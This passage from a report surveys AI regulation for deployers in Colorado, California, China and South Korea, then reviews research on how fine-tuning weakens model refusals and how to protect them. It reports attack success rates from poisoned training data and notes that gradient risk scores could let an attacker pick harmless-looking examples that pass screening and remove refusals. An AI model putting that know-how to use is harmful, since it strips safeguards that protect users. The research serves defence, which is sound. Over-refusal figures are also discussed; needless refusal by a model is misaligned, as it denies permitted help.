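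$$\left(\frac{5}{300}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{295}{300}\right)^2 \approx 0.967$$

So the presumption would apply to about 97% of the applicants even though the ranking had no influence at all.

Still, the presumption makes sense as a rule about who has to produce evidence, because the firm knows what its recruiter read and a rejected applicant does not. The October draft lets a deployer rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. A firm could show this with brief notes kept by its recruiters.

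Crenshaw also argues that the draft rules on human review are too prescriptive because the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and understand the output. Crenshaw's complaint about timing is more persuasive. Businesses will see the final rules only shortly before they take effect, and Attorney General Weiser has offered no grace period, saying only that he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". That statement does not bind him or his successor, and his last term ends in January 2027.

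Consumer groups want the rules to be tougher. EPIC, a privacy organisation, submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, and one of its lawyers testified at the October hearing.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the developer of the Grok model, sued Weiser in April 2026 to block the 2024 Act. It raised six constitutional claims, including that the Act violated free speech and equal protection. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later.

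On 27 April, at the parties' request, a magistrate judge barred the attorney general from starting any enforcement or investigation under the 2024 Act or any replacement passed in the same session. The bar covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order against enforcement. xAI must file that motion within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. If Weiser adopts them on the last permitted day, the deadline will be 29 January 2027. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket showed no such motion by mid-November.

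SB 26-189 will therefore probably take effect before anyone can enforce it. The order protects every business, and on a literal reading the attorney general could not later penalise a firm for ignoring the Act in January. But the Act still applies, and the order does not stop a rejected applicant from suing under anti-discrimination law. The order may also cover the Chatbot Safety Act, which amends the same part of Colorado's statutes.

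xAI will have a harder target this time. Its complaint attacked the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and an exemption for efforts to increase diversity, and the new Act contains neither. It could still argue that the required notices compel speech, but states already require businesses to make many factual disclosures.

### What the Dublin firm owes applicants in Colorado

The recruitment firm almost certainly does business in Colorado, since it finds staff for employers there. Its ranking is also very likely to influence who gets a job, so the firm is a deployer under SB 26-189 in versions A, B and C. The Act protects Colorado residents who apply for jobs and anyone whose access to an opportunity in Colorado the firm evaluates. An applicant in Cork who wants a job in Denver therefore has the same rights as a Colorado resident. If the firm's client sees and relies on the ranking,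 the client may be a deployer too, and the two should agree on who sends the notices.

The firm can easily give the first notice by putting a link beside the application form and another at the top of the chat. The rejection notices are harder because the firm has to describe what the assistant did. In an honest notice, the firm might explain that the assistant ranked the applicant 140th out of 300 and that a recruiter read only the top 40 applications. The firm may not want to send that, but the applicant would learn much more from it than from the usual polite rejection. It would also give the firm a reason to have someone read more applications.

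If one in ten of the 295 rejected applicants asks for human review, and each review takes 15 minutes, the firm will spend about seven and a half hours on reviews for one vacancy. The Act does not define "commercially reasonable", so a firm with thin margins could argue that this is too much. An applicant could reply that a firm that can rank 300 people in minutes can spend a day checking the result.

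The reviewer also needs to know the main factors behind the ranking, but a language model can write a convincing explanation that does not describe what determined the ranking. The firm would do better to have the assistant score each application separately against written criteria, which at least gives the reviewer scores to compare with the CV.

Fine-tuning changes the firm's duties little. The firm probably avoids a developer's duties even in version C, because it uses the assistant internally and does not let other companies make decisions with it. If it sold the ranking tool to its clients, it would become a developer and have to document the tool for them. The August draft would also have required the firm to seek the documentation for any covered technology inside the tool, and to pass that documentation on to clients that configure the tool further.

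Version records matter more after fine-tuning. A firm that retrains its model every year should be able to show which version ranked each applicant. In version A, the firm also needs to track when the cloud company changes the underlying model.

The Act sets no lower maximum penalty for small companies. A small firm that sent no rejection notices for one vacancy could face penalties of $5.9 million, based on 295 violations at $20,000 each. The EU maximum would be €300,000 if the firm's turnover were €10 million. A court is very unlikely to impose anything near $5.9 million for a first mistake, and the firm would normally have 60 days to correct it.

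### Companion chatbots

A deployer can breach the laws on companion chatbots if a safeguard fails, because those laws regulate how the system behaves. SB 26-189 instead regulates what a deployer tells people about a system.

California's SB 243 bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must also regularly remind them to take a break and must take measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

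New York requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Operators must also remind users that they are talking to a machine, at least every three hours in a long conversation. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

The New York and California laws cover different products. New York's definition focuses on systems that simulate a lasting relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. California's includes systems "capable of" meeting a user's social needs, so it may cover general assistants that aren't sold as companions. Both exclude ordinary customer-service bots.

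Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act is broader and, according to the law firm Seyfarth, targets general-purpose conversational services offered to the public. From January, operators must estimate users' ages, protect minors, respond to signs of suicide or self-harm and report to the attorney general every year. They also may not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. The August draft rules exempt assistants that a company restricts to its own staff.

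The draft rules also define evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. Such a method must be scientifically tested for sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) and specificity (how well it avoids false alarms). Examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and a question from the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. This is a sensible starting point, but researchers validated these tools on people answering set questions, so an operator would still need to test whether its filter recognises the same risk in open-ended conversation.

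The duty falls on the operator, so a start-up that builds a companion on a downloaded model cannot rely on the original developer's training. If the start-up's fine-tuning makes the model less likely to offer a crisis line, the start-up has to notice and fix that. New York's "reasonable efforts" standard leaves some room for honest failures. California's wording is stricter about having a protocol but doesn't set a success rate, so courts may have to decide how often a protocol can fail and still count as one. An operator that never retested its model after fine-tuning would struggle to defend itself in either state.

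The Dublin firm's assistant is not a companion, and its narrow purpose probably keeps it outside Colorado's chatbot law too. The firm should still plan for applicants who write desperate messages after repeated rejections.

### California, Texas and other states

California's new rules on automated decisions come from its privacy law and start on the same day as Colorado's Act. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the two cover mostly the same subjects but set very different thresholds.

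| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Size of business | Any | Above about $28 million in revenue, or data on 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal data |
| Tools that count | Those that materially influence a decision | Those that substantially replace human decision-making |
| Notice before use | Short public notice | Fuller notice of how the tool works and the right to opt out |
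| Main protection | Notice after an adverse decision, correction, human review | Access to information about the decision; an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |

In California, the rules do not cover a firm if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. In Colorado, the same review may not be enough, because a ranking can still affect the outcome by determining which applications even a careful recruiter reads first. Colorado's approach accounts for this subtler influence, but California's gives firms a stronger incentive to review applications properly.

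California's exception for hiring could also encourage testing. A business need not offer an opt-out or appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess a candidate's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A business relying on the exception would want evidence that the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate.

Texas law is much lighter. Its Act bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or to incite self-harm, violence or crime. An unequal effect on different groups alone does not prove intent. A deployer whose fine-tuned model accidentally ranks women lower therefore does not violate the Act, though federal employment law may still apply. Since January 2026, Illinois, by contrast, has banned uses of AI in employment that have a discriminatory effect.

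Like the EU, Minnesota bans AI "nudification" tools, and each violation can cost $500,000. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that xAI asked a court to block the law three days before it took effect on 1 August 2026. The court refused, mainly because xAI had waited so long and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling therefore provides little guidance on whether the ban violates free speech. xAI has appealed.

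Other states are adding narrower duties. Connecticut's CART Act began to apply on 1 October 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Employers there must disclose in mass layoff notices whether AI played a part. In 2026, California also enacted SB 813, which grew out of a proposal to license private bodies to certify AI models.

### Why SB 53 and RAISE do not reach ordinary deployers

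California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. SB 53 applies to developers that have used, or plan to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. RAISE follows a similar pattern. The computing threshold is roughly 200 million times what the Dublin firm's fine-tuning would use. Deployers can still learn something from the published frameworks about how a supplier tests its models.

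### The federal push against state laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state AI laws. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge these laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes the department's intervention in the Colorado lawsuit and the White House's March 2026 framework for national AI legislation as parts of the same policy.

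An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which stays in force unless a court strikes it down or valid federal law overrides (pre-empts) it. The administration has nevertheless continued to pressure states over their AI laws. In July 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

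The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but would let them keep regulating how the models are used. It is still a proposal, so it does not affect anyone's duties yet.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by developers. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord contains no commitments for ordinary deployers. They could benefit if auditors examined how well a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning, but Reuters did not describe such a commitment.

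Supporters of pre-emption argue that the AI market is national and that one state's rules can shape products everywhere. They also worry that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and hurt small ones most. For example, a firm that hires in both Colorado and California may face two legal tests and need two sets of notices for the same tool.

Opponents of pre-emption answer that it could leave people with less protection, because Congress has not passed a general law to replace the state ones. States have also long regulated employment, insurance and consumer protection, and they can correct their mistakes faster than Congress can. Colorado rewrote its law before it took effect, although pressure from industry and the threat of litigation clearly helped.

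For deployers, the case for pausing only development rules is weak, because the pause would mostly relieve the developers that SB 53 and RAISE cover. Deployers would still face different rules in Colorado and California. A broader pre-emption law could remove those differences, but it would need to replace the state duties with federal ones if rejected applicants were to keep any right to an explanation.

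Development and use are also hard to separate. SB 243 seems to regulate use, because it covers chatbots offered to users, but a company that trains its own companion model may have to change the training to comply. The December 2025 order excluded child safety from the state laws that its proposed federal legislation would override. That exclusion might preserve only part of SB 243, because much of the law also protects adults.

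## What do China and South Korea require of companies that offer chatbots?

China and South Korea both put duties on the company that offers a chatbot, even if another company trained the model. China's duties are much heavier. Many companies there must file or register their service with the authorities, and a national standard limits how often a model may fail to refuse when it should and how often it may refuse needlessly. South Korea relies mostly on notices and labels, with extra duties for uses such as hiring.

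### Who answers for a chatbot in China

China's basic rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. AGORA's English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), defines a provider as anyone who uses generative AI to offer services, including through a programming interface. A developer that sells access to its model and a shop that builds a chatbot on that model can therefore both be providers.

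Providers bear responsibility "as the producers of online information content", so a company answers for its chatbot's text much as if it had published the text itself. A company that discovers illegal content must stop and remove it, correct the problem (for example, through further training), and report it. A company that only writes instructions for a hosted model can't retrain that model, so it would have to rely on filters or on the developer.

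The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. If the Dublin recruitment firm opened its assistant to job seekers in Shanghai, the Measures would cover the chat but probably not the ranking, which only recruiters see. For the firm, this is almost the reverse of the priorities in EU and Colorado law. China's data protection law would still apply to the ranking.

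### Filing, registration and approved models

China requires a security assessment and an official filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization." The phrase is vague, but it seems likely to cover an open-ended public chatbot. A company could more easily argue that it doesn't cover a recruitment assistant that discusses only vacancies.

Companies that build on a model someone else has already filed have a lighter requirement. *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, explains that applications that directly call a filed model register with the regulator's local office instead of filing. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations. Registrations are now growing faster, with 224 in September and October compared with 133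 filings.

An application already in use must also display the name and official number of the filed or registered model it runs on, either prominently or on its product page. For its chatbot notice, the EU requires companies only to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

An earlier technical document, TC260-003, required companies building on another company's model to choose a filed one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published it in English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The national standard that replaced TC260-003 has no such clause, but a company still needs a filed model to use the lighter route.

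Fine-tuning makes the choice of route less certain. Version A of the Dublin assistant would call a filed model directly. In versions B and C, the firm would run an altered copy whose answers could differ from those the regulator's filing was based on. The notice does not address altered copies, so the firm would need to ask the local office whether registration was enough. The notice also does not mention the amount of computing power used for fine-tuning, an important factor in the EU.

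The authorities act against services that ignore the rules. The first phase of one campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

### The scores a model must reach

China's national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it. The main numbers below come from the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

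| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the model's answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, and 1,000 by software | At least 90% contain none of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The company writes the questions itself and should update all three question banks at least monthly. The bank used to test the model's answers must cover 31 types of risk, with at least 50 questions each for some types and 20 each for others.

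The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, according to the sales listing *Cybersecurity technology* (2025). The 90% figure is in the standard's main text, but the two refusal limits appear only in an appendix of reference methods. A company that wants to complete a filing still has good reason to meet all three, because one stated purpose of the standard is to support filing and registration. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and replacing their models quickly.

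Suppose a company fine-tunes a model for customer service, finds that it has become too compliant, and adds several hundred examples of refusals. It then runs the tests:

- Of 1,000 sampled answers, 940 contain none of the listed risks, in the check by people and in the check by software. The result is 94%, which passes.
- Of 300 questions it should refuse, the model refuses 291. The result is 97%, which passes.
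- Of 300 harmless questions, it refuses 24, including one about the retirement age for women. The result is 8%, which fails.

The model fails overall because a company must meet every limit. To pass, the model must eliminate at least nine needless refusals while losing no more than six correct ones. If both kinds of refusal depend on the same cues, such as any mention of age or sex, making the model more compliant may not work. The company would do better to train it on pairs of similar questions, one harmful and one harmless.

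### What the limits achieve

The 5% limit on needless refusals is the most useful of the three. Without it, a company could pass with a model that refused everything, since a bare refusal contains none of the listed risks. No EU or US rule covered so far sets such a limit.

The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a company whose fine-tuning has damaged the model can't reach the 90% by adding a filter. This is a sensible way to detect safety drift, but a customer of a hosted service may see only filtered answers and would then need the host's help to run the test.

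The standard requires companies to have a process for repeating their safety assessment after important updates. It does not define "important", but fine-tuning that changes how often a model refuses should count. This requirement comes closer than the EU AI Act to making ordinary chatbot companies retest a model after fine-tuning.

It also restricts the training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and it generally needs people's consent to train on their personal information. A recruiter's old correspondence, for example, could be off limits just because the people in it haven't consented. The retest is the more valuable requirement, because training on even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

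### What the limits miss

A sample of 300 questions leaves a lot to chance. If a model would needlessly refuse 6% of all the harmless questions the company might ask, it should fail. The probability that it passes anyway, with no more than 15 refusals in the sample, is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{15}\binom{300}{k}(0.06)^k(0.94)^{300-k} \approx 0.28$$

A model with a true rate of 4%, which should pass, would fail about 15% of the time. The test method does not call for repeated runs, so a company could retest until it got a good result. The company also controls the questions and could write easy ones.

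The standard's definition of safety is a larger difficulty. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The first group of risks covers violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. The second group covers discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, breaches of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields.

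The bank of questions to refuse has to cover only the first two groups. A model could therefore reach 95% partly by refusing to criticise the government, and the score would be weak evidence of whether it would help someone write malware. TC260-003 told companies to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that might deceive people or copy itself. The 2025 standard omits that passage. So a 95% refusal rate in China is not comparable with a score on a benchmark such as SORRY-Bench.

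The political rules also require a model to discuss certain subjects without producing anything on the list of risks. The bank of questions it must answer has to include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that avoids these subjects fails.

As an exception, specialised models may leave irrelevant subjects out of the bank of questions to answer, but those subjects then belong in the bank of questions to refuse. A recruitment assistant could be expected to refuse a harmless question about the Ming dynasty. Keeping a business chatbot on its subject may be reasonable, but this rule makes the refusal rate an even poorer measure of how well a model avoids harm.

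Because the tests look at answers one at a time, they would also miss bias that shows only across many rankings.

### Labels and companion chatbots

The Interim Measures require providers to label generated images and video. Since September 2025, separate measures have required visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's data. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes how China has built up its AI rules one application at a time since 2022. For example, the rules on synthetic media require algorithm filings from companies that offer the service and from some that only supply the technology.

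China's latest rules cover chatbots that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), exclude customer service, work assistants and similar tools that provide no such interaction. They would not cover the Dublin assistant.

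In China, a company that offers a companion chatbot must assess its safety before launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The company may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other companions. The rules, translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), also require a reminder about time spent for every two hours of continuous use, compared with every three hours in New York.

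In China, if a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This goes further than California's referral to a crisis service. This contact could save someone who would never call a helpline, but a false alarm would reveal a private conversation to someone the user may not want to know about it. Accurate detection therefore matters even more in China than in California, but the Chinese rules set no minimum accuracy.

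The rules deal directly with fine-tuning. Companies must manage the data they use for it, make answers safer through methods such as adversarial training (practice on deliberately difficult requests), and assess the safety of any synthetic data. The requirement to assess synthetic data makes sense because a model can pick up unwanted traits from the "teacher" model that generated the data.

Where other laws set no penalty, the maximum fine is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if the breach harms someone's life or health. These sums are small for a large company, so the power to suspend a service is a stronger threat. App stores must also check that companion apps have completed their assessments.

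China may soon move from recommended to binding standards for some systems. The weekly industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, 2026) reports that the standards authority began work on a mandatory safety standard for AI agents in July 2026. The government also promised to speed up work on a general AI law.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea already has a general AI law. The AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, took effect in January 2026, according to the January issue of Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The Act divides "AI business operators" into those that develop and supply AI and those that use it to offer their own products or services. A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model belongs to the second group.

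A "user" under the Act is whoever receives the product or service, including a business. An employer that buys a finished hiring tool and uses it to assess candidates is therefore probably a user, with few duties of its own. In the EU, the same employer would have a deployer's duties.

Both groups of operators must meet the transparency duties, whereas the EU splits its duties between providers and deployers. Operators must tell users in advance that a product or service relies on generative or high-impact AI. They must also label generated output as AI-generated and clearly disclose when realistic sound, images or video are artificial, with more flexibility for artistic works.

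"High-impact" AI is AI that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas, which include health care, transport, hiring and loan decisions. An operator has to consider beforehand whether its system qualifies, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If it does, the operator must:

- manage the system's risks and protect its users
- be able to explain, as far as technically possible, its results, the main criteria behind them and the training data
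- have people supervise it
- keep documents showing what the operator did to make it safe and reliable.

Operators should also try to assess the system's effect on basic rights, though they are only required to make an effort. Separate safety duties apply to systems trained with far more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

If the Dublin firm offered its assistant to applicants in Seoul, it would probably be an operator of high-impact AI in versions A, B and C. Fine-tuning would change the risks it had to manage and document. The Act sets no refusal rate or pass mark, so the firm would be freer than under the Chinese standard to choose relevant tests, such as comparing the rankings of men and women, but also to choose weak ones.

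An operator can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) if it fails to give the advance notice, disobeys an order to correct or stop a violation, or is based abroad and fails to appoint a required local representative. Poor risk management therefore leads to a fine only if the operator also ignores an order to fix it. The duties already apply, but the ministry announced a grace period for fines of at least a year, until late January 2027 at the earliest.

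## Which limits on fine-tuning keep safeguards working?

The most reliable limit is not to fine-tune, because a model with unchanged weights keeps whatever refusals its developer trained into it. If a deployer does fine-tune, adding a small number of safety examples to the training data has the best evidence, though nearly all of it comes from small open models. No method removes the need to test the finished model. Nobody outside the deployer can enforce limits on fine-tuning an open-weight model.

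### Whether to fine-tune at all

Deployers mostly fine-tune to give a model knowledge, a tone or a fixed format. They can often get the same result without changing the model's weights. They can write better instructions, perhaps with a few sample answers, or use retrieval, in which software searches the deployer's documents for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the prompt.

Retrieval is clearly better for the Dublin firm's vacancies, which change every week. A model trained on last month's list would keep recommending filled jobs. Instructions can set the tone of the replies. The firm can write its ranking criteria into the prompt, where recruiters can read and correct them. Training on past decisions would risk copying any unfair ones.

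Fine-tuning makes more sense when instructions have measurably failed, or when a small tuned model could replace an expensive one. OpenAI tells customers to set up tests before training, and to rethink the task or the prompt if 50 good examples make no difference. This advice is sound for both safety and cost because it prevents some unnecessary training.

### What the large hosts still allow

OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026. On 2 July, it also closed it to existing customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027.

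OpenAI said it was closing self-serve fine-tuning for reasons of convenience and cost. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the company's email to developers, which said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that prompting is "now cheaper and faster". The quoted passages do not mention safety. Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells tools for working with coding agents and may gain if customers stop training models, but the reasons come from OpenAI itself. The closure will still affect safety, because fewer altered copies of OpenAI's models will be in use.

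Existing customers have less time than the January training deadline suggests. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, tuned copies of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano were due to shut down on 23 October. Copies of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini follow on 14 January, so a copy trained just before the deadline would run for little more than a week. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running.

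Other hosts are more permissive:

- In a schedule from February, Microsoft (2026) let customers who signed up by 31 March keep training GPT-4.1 models until the base model retires, and then use the tuned copies for another year.
- Google opened fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash to all its customers in November.
- Amazon's cloud still offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude in May, according to Sawers.

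A firm that wants version B can therefore still have it, but probably not from OpenAI.

The firm should not let the same person train a model and approve its release. Microsoft's platform already separates these two permissions, but in version C the firm has to separate them itself. It should also record the data and settings of every training run and keep an untouched copy of the original weights so that it can revert to them.

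### Screening the training data

Some hosts check the training file before training. If Microsoft, for example, finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails. Microsoft then tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job.

How much a screen helps depends on the task. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on three tasks, first with clean data and then with data containing 10% harmful examples. They measured attack success, the share of harmful test requests that drew a harmful answer.

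| Task | Clean data | One-tenth harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 66.0% | 76.7% |
| Judging film reviews | 6.2% | 78.3% |
| Writing Python code | 46.4% | 86.9% |

Perfect screening of the fine-tuning data would have prevented most of the damage to safeguards from the film reviews, but very little of the damage from the maths problems. A deployer can't tell in advance which of these two datasets its own data will resemble.

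Removing personal details from the fine-tuning data takes little extra work and may limit the damage to safeguards, as the booking-support experiment suggested. A recruitment firm has good privacy reasons to remove them anyway.

### Picking out the risky examples

Ordinary screening for harmful content misses harmless examples that weaken refusals. Two 2026 studies try to find those examples by looking at the gradient, which describes how a training example would change the model's weights.

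Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, use the size of that push. For each batch of training examples, their method works like this:

1. Measure how badly the model predicts each answer, and drop the examples that are unusually easy or unusually hard. About 68% remain.
2. Compute the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
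3. Train only on the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median.

The team trained each of three models on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, one after another. The table gives averages across these stages and three random seeds.

| Model | Attack success, all data | Attack success, random sample | Attack success, selected examples | Task score, all data | Task score, selected examples |
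|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 54.2 | 58.1 |

The method needs no safety data and had almost no effect on task performance, though it took 51% more computation. Part of the safety gain comes from training on fewer examples, since training on random samples also made the models safer. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made the models even safer but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. All three models are small, and the Llama result varied a lot from stage to stage.

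Bach and colleagues find that the largest gradients tend to come from short-answer tasks, where the model would normally write a paragraph but the training examples contain only a word or two. The Dublin firm's file of applications marked "shortlist" or "reject" would be full of such examples. The firm could include a sentence of reasons with each decision, but only if recruiters recorded their reasons at the time, because reasons made up afterwards would teach the model to rationalise.

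The film reviews in the earlier table fit this explanation poorly. Their answers are about as short as possible, yet clean reviews did the least damage of the three tasks.

Wang and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach and ignore the size of the push. They reuse the "danger" and "safety" directions with which they measured drift. An example *z* gets a high risk score if its push Δ*W* points more towards danger than towards safety, summed over the parts *m* of the model:

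$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z) \rVert},\ \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle$$

Dividing by the length of Δ*W* removes the effect of its size. The team then drew five groups of 1,000 harmless examples from the Dolly dataset, ordered from most to least risky, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. Attack success fell steadily from 71.27% for the riskiest group to 2.55% for the safest. Scores computed on the 8-billion-weight model also sorted the examples correctly for models with 14 and 32 billion weights, so a deployer could do the scoring on a smaller, cheaper model. The scores transferred less well to another model family. A Llama model trained on the group that Qwen's scores ranked safest still had a 28% attack success rate.

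These studies conflict on whether size is informative. When Wang and colleagues left size in, their scores favoured short answers and mostly stopped predicting harm. The gap between the riskiest and safest groups shrank from 68.72 points to 12.54. But Bach and colleagues got good results from size alone, using different data and a rule that avoids both extremes. Until someone compares the two methods directly, a deployer should treat either as a way to reduce risk, not as proof that a dataset is safe.

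Direction scoring also has practical drawbacks. It requires training a deliberately harmful model first, which a hosted customer generally can't do. Wang and colleagues' main results don't show how well the safest examples teach the task. An attacker could also use the scores to choose harmless-looking examples that pass the host's screen and remove the model's refusals.

### Training methods that protect refusals

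The simplest method is to add safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, to the training file. Earlier work cited by Alssum and colleagues found that a share of up to 5% is enough and that larger shares make models refuse too much. In their own maths test, where 10% of the data was harmful, this method cut attack success from 76.7% to 5.8%, while accuracy fell from 22.4% to 21.4%. Any customer who can upload a training file can try this, but they should ask the host first, because an automatic screen might reject the harmful requests even though the answers refuse them.

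More elaborate methods change the training itself. Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of safety as forgetting and borrow techniques that researchers developed for models that learn one task after another. (Good results don't prove that forgetting is the cause, since practising refusals should help under most explanations.)

**Replay with stored scores.** Before fine-tuning, the trainer gives the safe model some harmful requests and saves *z*, the scores it assigns to possible next fragments of its answer. During fine-tuning, the model has to learn the new task and also keep its current scores *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) close to the saved ones:

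$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2\right]$$

The number λ sets the weight given to the old behaviour. Saved scores contain more information than a written refusal because they also record the probability the model assigned to each alternative.

At each step of fine-tuning, the trainer compares the weight update for the new task with the update that would improve the model's performance on a stored set of refusal examples. If the two conflict, the trainer removes the conflicting part of the new task's update before changing the weights.

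**Holding important weights in place.** The trainer estimates how much each weight *i* matters for safety, *F<sub>i</sub>*, and penalises movement away from its old value:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}}\right)^2$$

**Matching internal states** lets fine-tuning change the model's weights but requires the model's last internal state on each task example to stay close to the safe model's. This method needs no stored safety examples.

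Merging happens after ordinary fine-tuning. For each weight, the trainer keeps either the change from safety training or the change from the new task, whichever is larger.

These are the results for Llama-2-7B with clean data:

| Method | Maths: attack success | Maths: accuracy | Code: attack success | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
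| Replay with stored scores | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Correcting each step | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Matching internal states | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Holding important weights | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Merging | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

Replay did best overall. It produced 14 fewer correct maths answers out of 500 than ordinary fine-tuning. That difference could be chance, but every protective method scored below ordinary fine-tuning in maths, so some of the loss is probably real. Replay also worked with only 50 stored examples, and it still worked when a tenth of the training data was harmful. With that harmful data, attack success under step correction rose to 16.6% in maths.

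Replay's larger drawback is over-refusal. After maths training on data that was one-tenth harmful, the replay model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that merely sounded risky, against 1.3% for the ordinary fine-tune. Matching internal states appears to cause much less over-refusal, at 3.0%. On each of the three tasks, however, its reported attack success is identical to the decimal with clean and partly harmful data, which makes the figures hard to trust unless the experiment is repeated. Attack success rose to 55.6% when two-tenths of the data was harmful.

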